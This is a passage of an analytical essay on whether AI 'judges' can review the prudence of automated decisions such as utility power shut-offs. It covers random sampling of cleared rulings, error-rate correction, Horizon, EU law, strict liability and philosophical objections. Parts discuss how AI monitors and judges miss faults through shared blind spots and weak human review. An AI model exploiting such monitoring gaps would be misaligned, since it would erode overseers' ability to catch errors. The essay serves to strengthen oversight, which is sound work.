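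People should also review a random sample of real rulings, including decisions the judge cleared. At the leading AI companies, people mostly review cases selected in other ways. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50, which other automated systems help to select. Reading flagged transcripts can reveal false alarms, but not what the monitors missed.

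A fairly small sample of clearances could expose a bad judge. Suppose again that 2% of decisions are careless and that the judge wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. If it misses 60% of the careless decisions, 300 random clearances would include about four careless decisions on average, and the chance of finding none would be 2%. If it misses 10%, that chance would be 53%. Reviewers should reach their own view before seeing the judge's ruling, to limit automation bias. At three working days per case, the 300 reviews would take four people about a year.

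Published error rates would let outsiders correct the judge's totals. If *c* and *f* are again the shares of careless and sound decisions that the judge flags, then

estimated share of careless decisions = (share flagged − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

Suppose an AI judge catches 90% of careless decisions, wrongly flags 5% of the others, and flags 6.7% of all decisions. Then 2% of decisions are careless. If a shared blind spot had reduced the judge's real catch rate to 40%, it would flag only 5.7% of the same decisions. Anyone using the published 90% would then estimate that just 0.8% were careless, and the utility would look safer than it is.

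Kim and colleagues therefore recommend measuring error rates separately for each combination of judge and model. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a judge's error rates in its estimates and allows those rates to differ between types of case. For power lines, a regulator could publish one error rate for days with complete data and another for days when weather stations were offline.

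Error rates do not show which rulings are wrong, so individuals still need a right of appeal. The people who hear the appeal should not work for the judge's supplier. Like complaints, appeals mostly miss careless decisions that happened to do no harm, whereas a utility has every reason to contest a false finding of carelessness. Retraining the judge only on rulings overturned on appeal would therefore make it steadily more lenient, so the training data should also include the careless decisions that reviewers find in their random sample of clearances.

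## How do courts and regulators cope now, and could they do without an AI judge?

No court or regulator seems to have used an AI judge to decide whether another machine acted prudently. When disputes about automated decisions reach them, they mostly apply rules written for people.

In a Singapore case, a glitch led a currency trader's program to buy from a trading platform at about 1/250th of the true price. To decide whether there had been a mistake, the judge considered what the programmers had thought and expected, although they had played no part in the trades. The courts refused to let the platform undo the trades. In *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and the Law* (2021), the British judge Lord Sales suggests that this reasoning may come to seem illogical as programs act more independently. The reasoning would already be little help with a shut-off system that had learned from data,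 because the programmers' expectations would not explain why the system left one power line live on a windy afternoon.

### When an agency cannot give its reasons

American courts must set aside a federal agency's decision if it is "arbitrary and capricious". This test is more lenient than most tests of prudence, but it also depends on how the agency reached its decision. An agency may not rely on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, or entirely ignore an important part of the problem.

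Arvind Salem, a research intern at the Center for Progressive Reform, argues in The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) that an agency using an opaque model cannot know whether it has met either requirement. If the model used a forbidden factor and the agency followed its advice, the agency relied on that factor too. Amazon had this problem when it tried to build a model to rank job applicants. The model learned from mostly male résumés and marked down any that contained the word "women's". Amazon tried to remove the bias but abandoned the project because it could not guarantee that the model had no other biases.

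An agency that bought its model may be unable to explain it, because commercial licences often keep the design and training data secret. In a government study that Salem cites, more than half of the selected agencies mainly bought their generative AI instead of developing it.

Some errors are obvious once people know the reason for the decision. An algorithm in Arkansas cut an amputee's home care because the patient had no "foot problems", and people can see that this was unreasonable without an AI judge. A mistake spread over thousands of inputs would be much harder to recognise.

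Courts already face a similar problem with officials, who can reach a decision for an unlawful reason and then write down a lawful one. In response, courts mainly check that the agency followed proper procedures. Salem doubts this would work for AI. Officials swear an oath and have whistleblower protections that encourage candour, and a model has neither. Government could also choose not to rely on AI, whereas it has to rely on people despite their flaws.

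This argument omits an advantage of machines. A court could require an agency to rerun its model with one fact changed and file the results. Checking procedures that included such tests might therefore work better for AI than for people. The court would still need someone to judge whether the agency had run the right tests.

### What utility regulators ask for

In September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's utilities to file a complete inventory of their AI uses and disclose their policies for managing them. According to Utility Dive (2026), the commission will compare those policies with commonly accepted standards of AI governance. The commission's definition of AI covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions, so utilities would have to list an automated shut-off system. The commission acknowledged that it did not know how widely utilities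 were using AI.

Arizona's inquiry is more exploratory. The Arizona Corporation Commission (2026) opened it on 24 March to look into using AI to deliver energy and water more efficiently and reliably. The commission asked electricity, gas and larger water companies to describe their use of AI in areas such as forecasting and storm response, and planned a workshop before the end of the year.

Both states are examining systems and policies, as an auditor would, but neither has set a test for individual decisions. The documents could still simplify later disputes. Suppose a utility's filed policy requires its shut-off system to alert an engineer when nearby weather stations stop reporting. If the system carried on without alerting anyone, a regulator could find a breach without running a fire model.

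The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Policy on Use of Artificial Intelligence*, in force since September 2025, requires commissioners to decide impartially "based on independent consideration of the complete record" and describes AI as "a tool, not a decision maker". The lead analyst on a case must read every comment, and staff must check anything an AI writes against the original filings.

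An AI judge could probably advise Minnesota's commissioners if somebody filed its report in the record, where the parties could respond to it, but the commissioners could not simply adopt its finding. The policy also forbids staff from entering security information or trade secrets into any AI system, because the commission cannot ensure the data stay safe. A shut-off record might contain both, so the commission would first need a secure system.

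The duty to consider the complete record suits a case made up of documents. An automated decision can rest on millions of sensor readings, which no commissioner could read, so the commissioners would need a summary. If an AI wrote it, they would depend on the AI even though they made the final decision.

### Horizon

When Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting software, showed money missing from branches, the Post Office prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters who ran them. According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud or false accounting between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from the faulty system.

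English law used to be stricter about computer evidence. Under a 1984 act, a prosecutor who relied on a computer document had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. Computer Weekly revealed that the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission, the official body that recommends legal reforms, in 1995 to support changing this rule. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and the rule ended in 2000.

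Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If a defendant shows that the software may have failed, the prosecution has to prove that it worked. But a sub-postmaster who saw only an unexplained shortfall on a screen had little chance of finding that evidence.

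The presumption may not be entirely to blame. *On Trusting Technology*, a commentary reposted by GoActuary, notes that, as far as its writer knows, nobody ever quoted the presumption in a sub-postmaster's case. If so, courts and lawyers may have trusted Horizon without relying on the presumption, and repealing it would not be enough to stop them trusting the next system.

Reform has been slow. The ministry had requested the proposals in *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020), published by the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies, but the government did not issue its call for evidence until January 2025. It proposed that any change should cover only evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not text messages, photographs or breathalyser readings. In response, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project based at Northumbria Law School, proposed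 three levels of scrutiny, with the most for complex systems that work with probabilities and the least for regulated devices that follow fixed rules. It also proposed moving the burden of proof to the prosecution.

In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, if a party reasonably challenged computer evidence, the court would have had to satisfy itself that the evidence was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that she withdrew the amendment. Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, believed after meeting the minister that she would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules instead. He pointed out that this would leave the presumption in place.

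The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* included computer evidence under the hearsay rules, but the amendments it made in June, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, left those rules unchanged. According to its *12 June 2026 minutes*, the committee also cannot determine whether expert evidence is admissible, which is a matter for the common law.

The usual objection to reform is that it could cause long delays, because almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence. The government made this argument in 2024 against changing the burden of proof. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, replied that if such evidence is so pervasive, it matters even more that the law allows people to challenge it, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*. Lord Arbuthnot added that France, Germany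 and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function.

American rule-makers are undecided too. A proposed federal Rule 707 would hold some machine-generated evidence to the reliability test that expert witnesses have to pass. In May 2026, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) recommended more study before any action. Utah already has its own Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence, which took effect in March, according to the Utah Courts' *Rules of Evidence* (2026).

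Courts could repeat the Horizon disaster if they presumed that an AI judge was right. A customer who disputed a power cut would then have to disprove both the shut-off system's log and the judge's finding without access to either system. Courts should instead presume nothing about the judge's accuracy, require whoever relies on its finding to produce its error rates on similar cases, and let the other side test the judge. Bulgarian courts already do something like this with transcripts of intercepted calls. As Bankova and Dimitrov explain, if the accused disputes a transcript, the court has to obtain the original recording, let the parties listen and compare the two.

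Such access would matter most when the system's owner could spend heavily on litigation. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords that the Post Office had spent more than £100 million defending its position on Horizon, according to Parallel Parliament. He said it was now opposing the first appeal over Capture, the software it used before Horizon.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if a court uses it to research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. The same goes for AI used this way in arbitration and similar procedures when the outcome has legal effects. An AI judge that assessed prudence for a court would qualify as high-risk. A utility regulator may not count as a "judicial authority" under the Act, so the same software might not have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk AI if a regulator used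 it.

High-risk systems must keep logs and meet standards of accuracy. People must also be able to oversee them, which means understanding their limits, watching for automation bias, and being able to reject an output or stop the system. According to the Act's preamble, AI may support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for courts' AI and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

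The acting system might be high-risk as well, because the Act's high-risk category includes safety components in the supply of electricity. The Act requires companies to keep the logs for at least six months, but a lawsuit over a fire could easily begin later. It also gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system contributes to certain decisions about them, but it exempts critical infrastructure, so a household that lost power could not use this right to find out why. Another European law, the Data Act, requires companies to share data from connected devices under certain conditions, which may help some parties obtain evidence.

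The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them only if a law authorises them, they are necessary for a contract with the person, or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention and contest the result.

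These protections cover individuals, so a utility could not invoke them against a finding of carelessness, but a customer whose claim an AI judge had rejected might be able to. The regulator could not avoid the rule by calling the AI an adviser. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to offer a contract.

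An AI judge could probably satisfy European law if it kept proper records and a person with enough time and expertise made the final ruling. An AI that made binding rulings in court would conflict with the AI Act's preamble, and a law authorising it would need safeguards for the people affected. Making human oversight effective is harder, because people often supervise algorithms poorly. A human judge who approved 100 AI findings a day would meet the letter of these rules but might not catch any mistakes.

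### How far machines already adjudicate

AI can go furthest in arbitration, because the parties can agree on who decides. The makers of Arbitrus, the AI arbitrator tested on invented disputes, designed it to decide cases for parties who choose it in a contract. The American Arbitration Association is more cautious. In November 2025 it introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI drafts the award, and a human arbitrator reviews it before issuing it.

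Consent would work well in a dispute between a utility and the company that supplied its shut-off system, since both could negotiate the terms. It is a weaker basis for judging customers' complaints, because customers have to accept the utility's standard contract to get electricity. Lord Sales makes a similar point about online platforms, whose users may have no real choice about the terms. A neighbour whose house burned down might have no contract with the utility.

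Chinese courts use AI in ordinary lawsuits, partly to warn judges about unusual rulings. In a 2022 opinion, the Supreme People's Court barred AI from deciding cases in place of judges and allowed judges to decline to use it.

Judges who wanted to avoid explaining themselves could respond to a warning by changing a correct ruling. At a workshop in Estonia, one participant observed that digital systems put a kind of peer pressure on judges (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023, *Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice*). An AI that flagged every unusual finding of prudence could have the same effect on a regulator's staff.

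Estonia had no robot judges, although newspapers and researchers made it famous as the first country to let them decide small claims. Cantero Gamito and Gentile describe a much more cautious country, where a bill presented to parliament in 2022 would have significantly limited both automated decisions that involve discretion and the government's use of self-learning algorithms. Some lower-court judges still found paper more efficient than their glitchy information system.

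### Paying for harm without proving fault

A legislature could make a finding of prudence unnecessary by imposing strict liability. A system's operator would then pay for the harm the system caused, however careful the system was, so no court would have to examine how it decided. In the power-line case, the shut-off system estimated a 0.8% chance of a $500 million fire, and an outage would cost customers $2.5 million. If the utility had to pay for either harm, its expected cost would be $4 million for leaving the line live and $2.5 million for cutting the power. Cutting the power would save the utility money, and it is also the better choice for the public.

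This works only if the utility pays for harm from both fires and outages. If it paid only for fires, it would cut the power far too often. Paying for outages would mean compensating thousands of customers for small losses, perhaps with a fixed sum per hour. Someone would still have to prove that the line caused the fire.

California already has a form of strict liability for wildfires. Under a doctrine called inverse condemnation, property owners can recover damages from a utility whose equipment caused a fire without showing that it was negligent. But the utility's prudence still matters when it seeks to pass the cost on to its customers. After settling claims over fires in 2007, San Diego Gas & Electric asked to recover $379 million from customers. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) refused in 2017, finding that the company had not managed its equipment prudently.

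The state could stop utilities from recovering any of these costs, which would make the prudence review unnecessary too. Even a careful company would then have to pay for accidents caused by bad luck, and a single fire might cost more than it could pay. PG&E filed for bankruptcy in January 2019 facing potential wildfire liabilities of more than $30 billion. Lord Sales notes that a 2017 resolution of the European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance and a compensation fund for harm caused by robots. Insurers would want to know how careful a system was before setting a price, but they could rely partly on accident rates and tests and would not need a ruling on each decision.

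Strict liability compensates victims well, but it does not identify the fault that engineers should fix. It is also less useful when money cannot repair the harm. For example, a patient who has lost necessary home care mainly needs an agency to correct the decision.

### An expert commission

Lord Sales proposes a public commission of programmers, assisted by lawyers and ethicists, to examine important algorithms. It could read a company's secret code in confidence, hear from the public and publish as much of its findings as possible. A court could also refer code to it for a neutral assessment, so the parties would not have to rely on rival experts.

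Such a commission would remove two of the obstacles to checking a machine, commercial secrecy and lack of expertise, but it would not make a large neural network any easier to follow. The commission's experts would need to test the system, and might well use an AI to do so.

It would also be too small to review every decision. If 50 experts each worked 1,600 hours a year and a thorough review took 200 hours, they could complete 400 reviews a year. That might be enough for the most serious disputes about power lines, but not for the 288,000 decisions that one shut-off system could make in a day.

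Lord Sales suggests two ways to make better use of limited time. A person dissatisfied with a decision could ask for a slower, more detailed assessment, and courts could group cases that seem to share a fault. If one outdated forecast caused 500 complaints, for example, a single investigation could settle most of them. He admits that the commission would be expensive and would be one expert elite monitoring another. Publishing its reports would let outsiders criticise it, although few would have the expertise to find its mistakes.

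### Approval before use, or a ban

A regulator could instead require approval of each system before anyone uses it. The European Parliament called in 2019 for an impact assessment before any algorithm makes decisions, although Lord Sales doubts that government departments have the skills to do these assessments well. Approval could prevent a plainly unsafe shut-off system from being used on the grid. But, like a driving licence, it would not settle whether a particular decision was careless. Tests would probably miss rare faults, and every major update would need a new approval.

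Approval is more useful if it comes with precise conditions. A regulator might allow the system to act alone only when at least 95% of the weather stations near a line are reporting. If the system acted with a third of them offline, an ordinary program could detect the breach, and nobody would have to debate what a competent system would have done. Such conditions would make some hard cases easy to decide, although meeting them would not prove that the system had acted prudently.

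The most drastic option is to ban opaque systems from decisions that somebody may later have to defend as prudent. Reviewers could then follow each decision from its inputs to its output, but any accuracy the opaque system added would be lost. If that system would have prevented two more $500 million fires in ten years than a simple rule, the ban would cost the public $1 billion, less any extra cost of the system's outages. The people who replaced the system would not be transparent either, and a judge of Estonia's Supreme Court remarked at the workshop that judges are black boxes too.

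A complete ban would also rule out much of what utilities do now, since PG&E's meteorologists already rely on machine-learning forecasts. A narrower law could require a published rule only for the final step of cutting the power. Most disputes would then be about the forecast, for example whether a careful system could have put the risk of fire at 0.8%. A commission could investigate a few of these each year, but if there were thousands, an AI judge might be the only practical way to examine them all. People would still need to make the rulings.

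## Is judgement something a machine should not be given?

AI judges make mistakes that people struggle to catch, which gives people practical reasons to keep making the rulings themselves. Some critics would want people to make the rulings even if AI judges made no mistakes. They object to what a machine is rather than how often it is right, so better test results would not answer their objections.

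### Practical wisdom

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle describes prudence (*phronesis*, often translated as practical wisdom) as the ability to deliberate well about what is good for human beings. It deals with particular situations, so people need experience to acquire it. Aristotle observes that young people can excel at geometry but do not seem to be prudent. He distinguishes prudence from cleverness, which is skill at reaching any goal, good or bad. A prudent person must also have good goals, which depend on good character.

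This account supports an argument against AI judges. Judging whether a decision was prudent requires practical wisdom, which requires experience of human life and a good character. A machine has neither, so it cannot judge prudence, however well it calculates.

Aristotle himself provides a reply by separating prudence from *synesis*, or good understanding. Both deal with the same questions, but people use prudence to decide what to do and understanding only to judge, for example when they listen to someone else's account of a practical matter. An AI judge reviews decisions that another system has already made, so it needs understanding more than prudence. But Aristotle thought people who have one of these abilities usually have the other, so he might not have trusted a judge that had only understanding.

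The law requires less than Aristotle did, because courts assess conduct and not character. A trustee who diversifies only from fear of a lawsuit still meets the legal standard.

The objection is strongest when a general rule does not fit the case. Aristotle wrote that a fair judge then corrects the rule as the lawmaker would have done. He compared this to the lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone. If a power shut-off system's rules count every household equally, but one household has a child on a ventilator, a wise judge would see why the rule is wrong there. A language model might see it too, since people have written a great deal about such cases. But when GPT-5 decided which state's law applied to a car crash, it may have treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule, which is the opposite of what Aristotle wanted.

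### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built the early chatbot ELIZA in 1966 and was disturbed when users believed it was intelligent. Ten years later he wrote a book against giving computers certain kinds of work. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions, and might even get some right, but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks" (quoted in *Judging Computation*, Berry 2024). He thought judging demands wisdom, and nobody yet knew how to make a computer wise.

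According to the Social Science Research Council's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum distinguished deciding from choosing. Deciding is a calculation, which people can program. Choosing takes judgement, which can include non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

An argument based on what nobody "yet" knows could fail once people learn more. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, gave a reason that would still apply. He saw no limit to how intelligent a computer could become, but he thought its intelligence would always be alien in some human matters because a computer learns about the world differently from a person.

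John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence", disagreed. His *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976) pointed to people who cannot see, hear or speak but come to understand the world much as others do, so very different experience does not always prevent understanding. The comparison is imperfect because those people still have human bodies, needs and families. A language model has none of these, although it learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who do.

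Their exchange was about psychotherapy, not courts. Weizenbaum feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, even if the treatment relieved their symptoms. McCarthy thought that work on computer psychotherapists was premature, but saw nothing immoral in it if researchers took medicine's usual precautions and tested for effectiveness and side effects. A regulator could test an AI judge in the same way, by asking people who lost their cases whether they felt listened to and comparing their answers with those of people who lost before a human judge.

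McCarthy also argued that when a program gives wrong answers because of bad assumptions, people should criticise the assumptions, not rationality. If an AI judge measures the harm of an outage by lost electricity sales and ignores the danger to patients, people can correct the measure. Weizenbaum could reply that choosing the measure is the kind of decision he wanted to reserve for people. The two positions are compatible as long as people can make the important choices before a case arises, but they conflict when a case raises a question of values that nobody anticipated, such as whether a utility may repeatedly cut off the same poor neighbourhood because its lines are the oldest.

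### Does it matter how a judge reaches an answer?

Paar, the Graz legal scholar who finds AI lacking in fact-finding, legal assessment and justification, argues that gradual improvement will never fix these shortcomings, because AI differs from a human judge in kind and not just in degree. In Paar's view, a text counts as a legal opinion partly because of how the judge reached the decision and whether the judge understood the reasons for it. AI can produce a text that looks the same, but without this understanding.

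Paar draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in accordance with it. For example, a parked car stays within the speed limit without following it. Paar concludes that a society that wanted AI judges would have to rethink the role of courts in a democracy, and with it the nature of law.

In *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), the American law professor Volokh argues the opposite, that a judge should be assessed by results. In the proposed test, an AI and perhaps ten average human judges write opinions on the same cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, reads the opinions without knowing who wrote them. Volokh would consider the AI good enough if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average human's. It would not have to be perfect, because the judges it would replace are not perfect.

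Volokh measures persuasion because people disagree about which rulings are wise or correct, but each reader can say whether an opinion convinced them. The AI would write the best opinion it could for each possible outcome and then choose the most persuasive one. If the AI did this well as an assistant, courts could promote it, much as a law firm stops checking every draft when it makes an associate a partner.

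Volokh answers the objection about rules by imagining two machines. Judge Hal runs on programmed legal rules, while Judge Robby generates millions of possible opinions and compares them with past rulings. If experts find Robby's opinions more consistent with the law than Hal's, Volokh sees no reason to prefer Hal just because it "really" follows rules. He also treats a judge's oath as a means to fair and sound results, so a machine that produced such results would not need one.

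This is a good answer to Paar if the purpose of a court is to produce sound rulings, but it is less convincing if the purpose is also to have somebody think about the case. Volokh requires an AI's opinion only to give reasons that support the result, not to explain why the AI reached it. That difference matters to a losing party who wants to know whether the judge considered her argument. Some human judges also write down reasons that did not persuade them.

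Volokh's test also depends on readers being able to follow the opinions. Suppose an AI judge hears 100 disputes about shut-offs. In 80 of them, the panel can follow the evidence, and the more persuasive opinion is right 95% of the time. In the other 20, the answer depends on a fire model that nobody on the panel can check, and the more persuasive opinion is right only half the time. The panel might be persuaded by all 100 opinions, but 14 would be wrong, and 10 of those would be among the 20 cases that the panel could not check.

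Volokh expects retired judges to resist manipulation because they have spent decades listening to lawyers. That experience would help them notice an appeal to sympathy, but not that a fire risk given as 0.8% should have been 0.4%. Volokh would test fact-finding separately, by giving the AI cases whose facts are already known, perhaps because conclusive evidence emerged later. This is sensible, but whether someone acted prudently often depends on a probability, which later evidence cannot settle. The persuasion test is therefore best suited to the part of a ruling that applies an agreed standard to agreed facts.

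### Authority and reciprocity

An AI judge could pass every test and still lack the right to rule. Chesterman argues that the authority of law depends on the process as well as the result. When the law leaves room for discretion, people must be able to trace the choice to a being "capable of weighing uncertain values" and of taking responsibility for what it chose. A machine is not such a being, even if its rulings are consistent. Chesterman would let machines make many routine decisions, but would give them final discretion only if people were also ready to give up political control.

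The philosopher John Tasioulas, whom Chesterman cites, adds that the rule of law involves reciprocity. This could mean that the judge and the person judged live under the same laws, and either could one day be in the other's position. Unlike an AI judge, a commissioner who rules that a shut-off was reasonable might lose power on the next windy evening.

Pagallo describes a similar disagreement between two United Nations experts over robots on the battlefield. Philip Alston thought that a missile fired from a drone raised the same legal question as a gun fired by a soldier, namely whether its use complied with humanitarian law. Christof Heyns thought there was a further question of whether people should ever fully automate lethal force. People who agree with Alston will probably find Volokh persuasive, while those who agree with Heyns will probably side with Chesterman.

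Defenders of AI judges can reply that authority comes from the public, which could choose to give it to a machine. Volokh accepts that AI judges in the United States would need special constitutional authorisation, backed by far more than a bare majority. On a smaller scale, a consumer group and a business group could agree on test cases and acceptable results, then both endorse an AI arbitrator that produced those results. A regulator could do something similar with utilities and their customers.

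Such consent would give the system as a whole some authority, but nobody would have weighed the particular case. A legislature might approve an AI judge years before the judge rules that a utility owes a family nothing for their burned house. Chesterman's objection therefore still mostly holds when the ruling depends on contested values. It is much weaker when the AI judge only confirms that a system broke a numerical limit, because that involves no discretion for a person to take responsibility for.

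Reciprocity is harder to assess, because human judges are often much richer and safer than the people before them, and large public agencies already make many decisions without any personal contact. A person who could never afford a lawsuit might prefer a cheap ruling from a machine to none. But this is a reason to make justice affordable, and AI advice to human judges might do that too.

### Who would answer for a wrong ruling?

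On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The argument behind this warning is that somebody must answer for a wrong decision and a machine cannot, so if people treat the machine as the decision-maker, there may be nobody to hold responsible.

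Brown, a law lecturer at Swansea University, argues in *AI and trusteeship* (2025) that English law lets trustees delegate some of their work but assumes that the delegate is a legal person who can hold responsibility, which an AI is not. Brown concludes that an AI may keep records, monitor investments and analyse markets, but must leave every discretionary decision to the trustee, who remains liable for the result.

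Brown also argues that some of these decisions are too subtle for current AI. In *Lloyds Bank v Duker* (1987), trustees held nearly all the shares in a company that owned a hotel worth about £3 million. One beneficiary was entitled to 46/80 of the shares and asked for them. That was a majority stake, which is worth more per share than a minority stake, so he would have received more than 46/80 of the value. The court had the trustees sell the shares on the open market and divide the money instead. Brown's claim that this judgement is beyond current AI is doubtful, because the extra value of control is a standard idea in finance that a current model could well recognise. The argument about responsibility does not depend on this point, since an AI that found the right answer would still have no legal duty to the beneficiaries.

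Anselmo Reyes thinks that an AI could be an acceptable trustee for many trusts and could also decide trust disputes. People whom the law calls "protectors" would assist it, and contract law would deal with programming errors. Brown disagrees, replying that these arrangements do not give the AI legal personality or excuse human trustees from their duties.

The law can make people or companies responsible for a machine's decisions even if the machine itself is not, so responsibility would disappear only if legislators failed to assign it. Brown notes that Britain's Automated Vehicles Act protects a person in a self-driving car from blame and places responsibility on insurers, software developers and manufacturers. The Pope likewise called for institutions to apply ethical principles that are already well known.

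For a judge, responsibility means giving reasons, accepting reversal on appeal, facing public criticism and, in extreme cases, losing office. It rarely means paying damages, because in many countries nobody can sue a judge over a wrong ruling. An appeal court could reverse an AI's ruling, and a regulator could withdraw the AI from use. Nobody can make an AI feel ashamed, but shame matters mainly because it makes judges careful, and testing might produce the same care in an AI.

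Officials can choose an AI judge carefully and still be unable to justify its individual rulings. The head of a regulator could truthfully say that staff had picked the judge carefully and tested it every month, but could not explain why it was right to reject one family's claim. The law could solve this problem by requiring a named official to adopt each ruling and defend it on appeal. That official would need time to understand each case, which would remove some of the savings that made an AI judge attractive.

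### Losing the ability to object

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher argues that governments may lose legitimacy by relying on algorithms, even if their decisions improve. He holds that public decisions are legitimate only if people can take part in the process and understand it, and governments increasingly rely on algorithms that people cannot follow or influence. Danaher modelled the argument on the worry about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. He considers both resisting the trend and adapting to it, but doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

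An AI judge of prudence could pose a severe form of this threat. If a homeowner said that the wind was terrifying on her street that afternoon, the AI judge might reply that her observation raised its estimate from 0.42% to 0.43%. It would have considered her evidence, but she could not tell whether it had weighed it correctly, and she would have nothing to say in response.

The people who run the system could lose their skills as well. If an AI judge investigated every disputed shut-off for ten years, new staff at the regulator would never have worked through one themselves, so they would find it harder to notice when the AI was wrong. Volokh recognises that if AI replaced all the junior lawyers in law firms, there might be no experienced lawyers left after some decades to correct its drafts. The same problem would eventually affect Volokh's test, which relies on retired human judges.

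A regulator could preserve the skill by reserving some cases for people. Suppose it handles 500 disputes a year, sends a random 10% of them to people working without the AI judge, and allows 200 hours for each case. These 50 cases would take 10,000 hours, or about six experts working full-time for a year. The regulator could also compare their findings with the AI's.

The public's ability to object would be harder to preserve, but AI might increase it. Few homeowners can afford an expert in fire modelling. With an AI adviser, a homeowner could find out that the utility's forecast was six hours old and raise this with the AI judge. She would be relying on an adviser she could not fully check, as she would with a human expert now. Current procedures are not always open either. Brown notes that English trustees do not have to give beneficiaries the reasons for their conclusions.

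Danaher's argument is therefore strongest if the AI judge replaces a process that people can follow, such as a hearing about a cancelled benefit. It is weaker if the alternative is a dispute between experts that only large companies can afford, or no review.

### Is judging a machine a special case?

Many of the reasons for wanting a human judge seem not to apply when the defendant is a machine, and Chesterman's case for using AI to regulate AI draws on this difference. In a fuller version of the argument, human judges matter because a person on trial deserves understanding, respect and perhaps mercy. An automated shut-off system has no dignity or remorse, so on this view an AI may judge it.

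The argument succeeds if the finding affects only the machine. Engineers might use an AI judge to look for careless decisions among the 288,000 that a shut-off system makes each day, then correct the fault. If the judge wrongly criticised a decision, the engineers would waste some time but would not wrong the system. The objections give them little reason to stop, though they should keep enough skill to tell a good correction from a bad one.

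The argument fails when the finding determines who bears a loss. Suppose the system left a power line live, a fire destroyed a family's house, and the AI judge found the decision prudent. The finding does not affect the machine, but the utility may avoid paying and the family may get no compensation.

Parts of the objections do not apply in that case, including most of Paar's doubts about AI's social skills. Aristotle's concern with character also matters less, because nobody is assessing the shut-off system's character.

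Other parts of the objection remain. Someone must decide how much inconvenience and danger customers should accept to reduce the risk of fire, and Weizenbaum wanted people to make that kind of choice. The family can still ask who takes responsibility for the ruling, why a machine that cannot lose a house should make the final decision, and how they can challenge it. The concern about responsibility grows, because neither the system that left the line live nor the one that approved its decision can be held accountable to them.

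Bennett Moses reaches a similar conclusion about Chesterman's special case. Outside the courtroom, using AI to regulate AI can at most turn a legal issue into one a computer can resolve, which does not protect the values Chesterman wanted to preserve. Even a fixed limit that a program can check reflects the legislators' choice of who bears the remaining risk.

### If the AI judge only advises

Many critics would accept an AI judge that recommends a finding and leaves the ruling to a person. That arrangement largely answers the objections about wisdom and authority, provided that the person really decides. A commissioner can notice the child on the ventilator, reject the recommendation and explain why, so somebody has weighed the values and can take responsibility for the result.

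The objection about responsibility changes because there is now a person to blame, but it may be unfair to blame someone who had ten minutes to review an analysis of a million readings. Pagallo cites the requirement that people who control AI be "cognitively, physically and morally capable" of the task. A commissioner who cannot understand the fire model does not meet this requirement, even if the ruling is legally theirs.

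Limiting an AI judge to advice does little to prevent the loss of skill, since people who mostly watch a machine get less practice than people who do the work. It can even be more dangerous than openly delegating the decision. A regulator would probably insist on extensive tests before letting an AI judge rule alone, but it might accept a weaker system if it expected a person to catch the errors. If that person then approved nearly everything, the AI would in effect be ruling alone without having passed those tests.

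Dividing the work clearly would reduce this danger. The AI judge could verify the record, rerun the shut-off system and report a range of risk estimates, without recommending a finding. The commissioner would decide what information a competent system should have had and how to weigh a fire against an outage, and would write the reasons. As a simple check, the commissioner should be able to explain the ruling to the family and answer their questions without saying that the AI recommended it.
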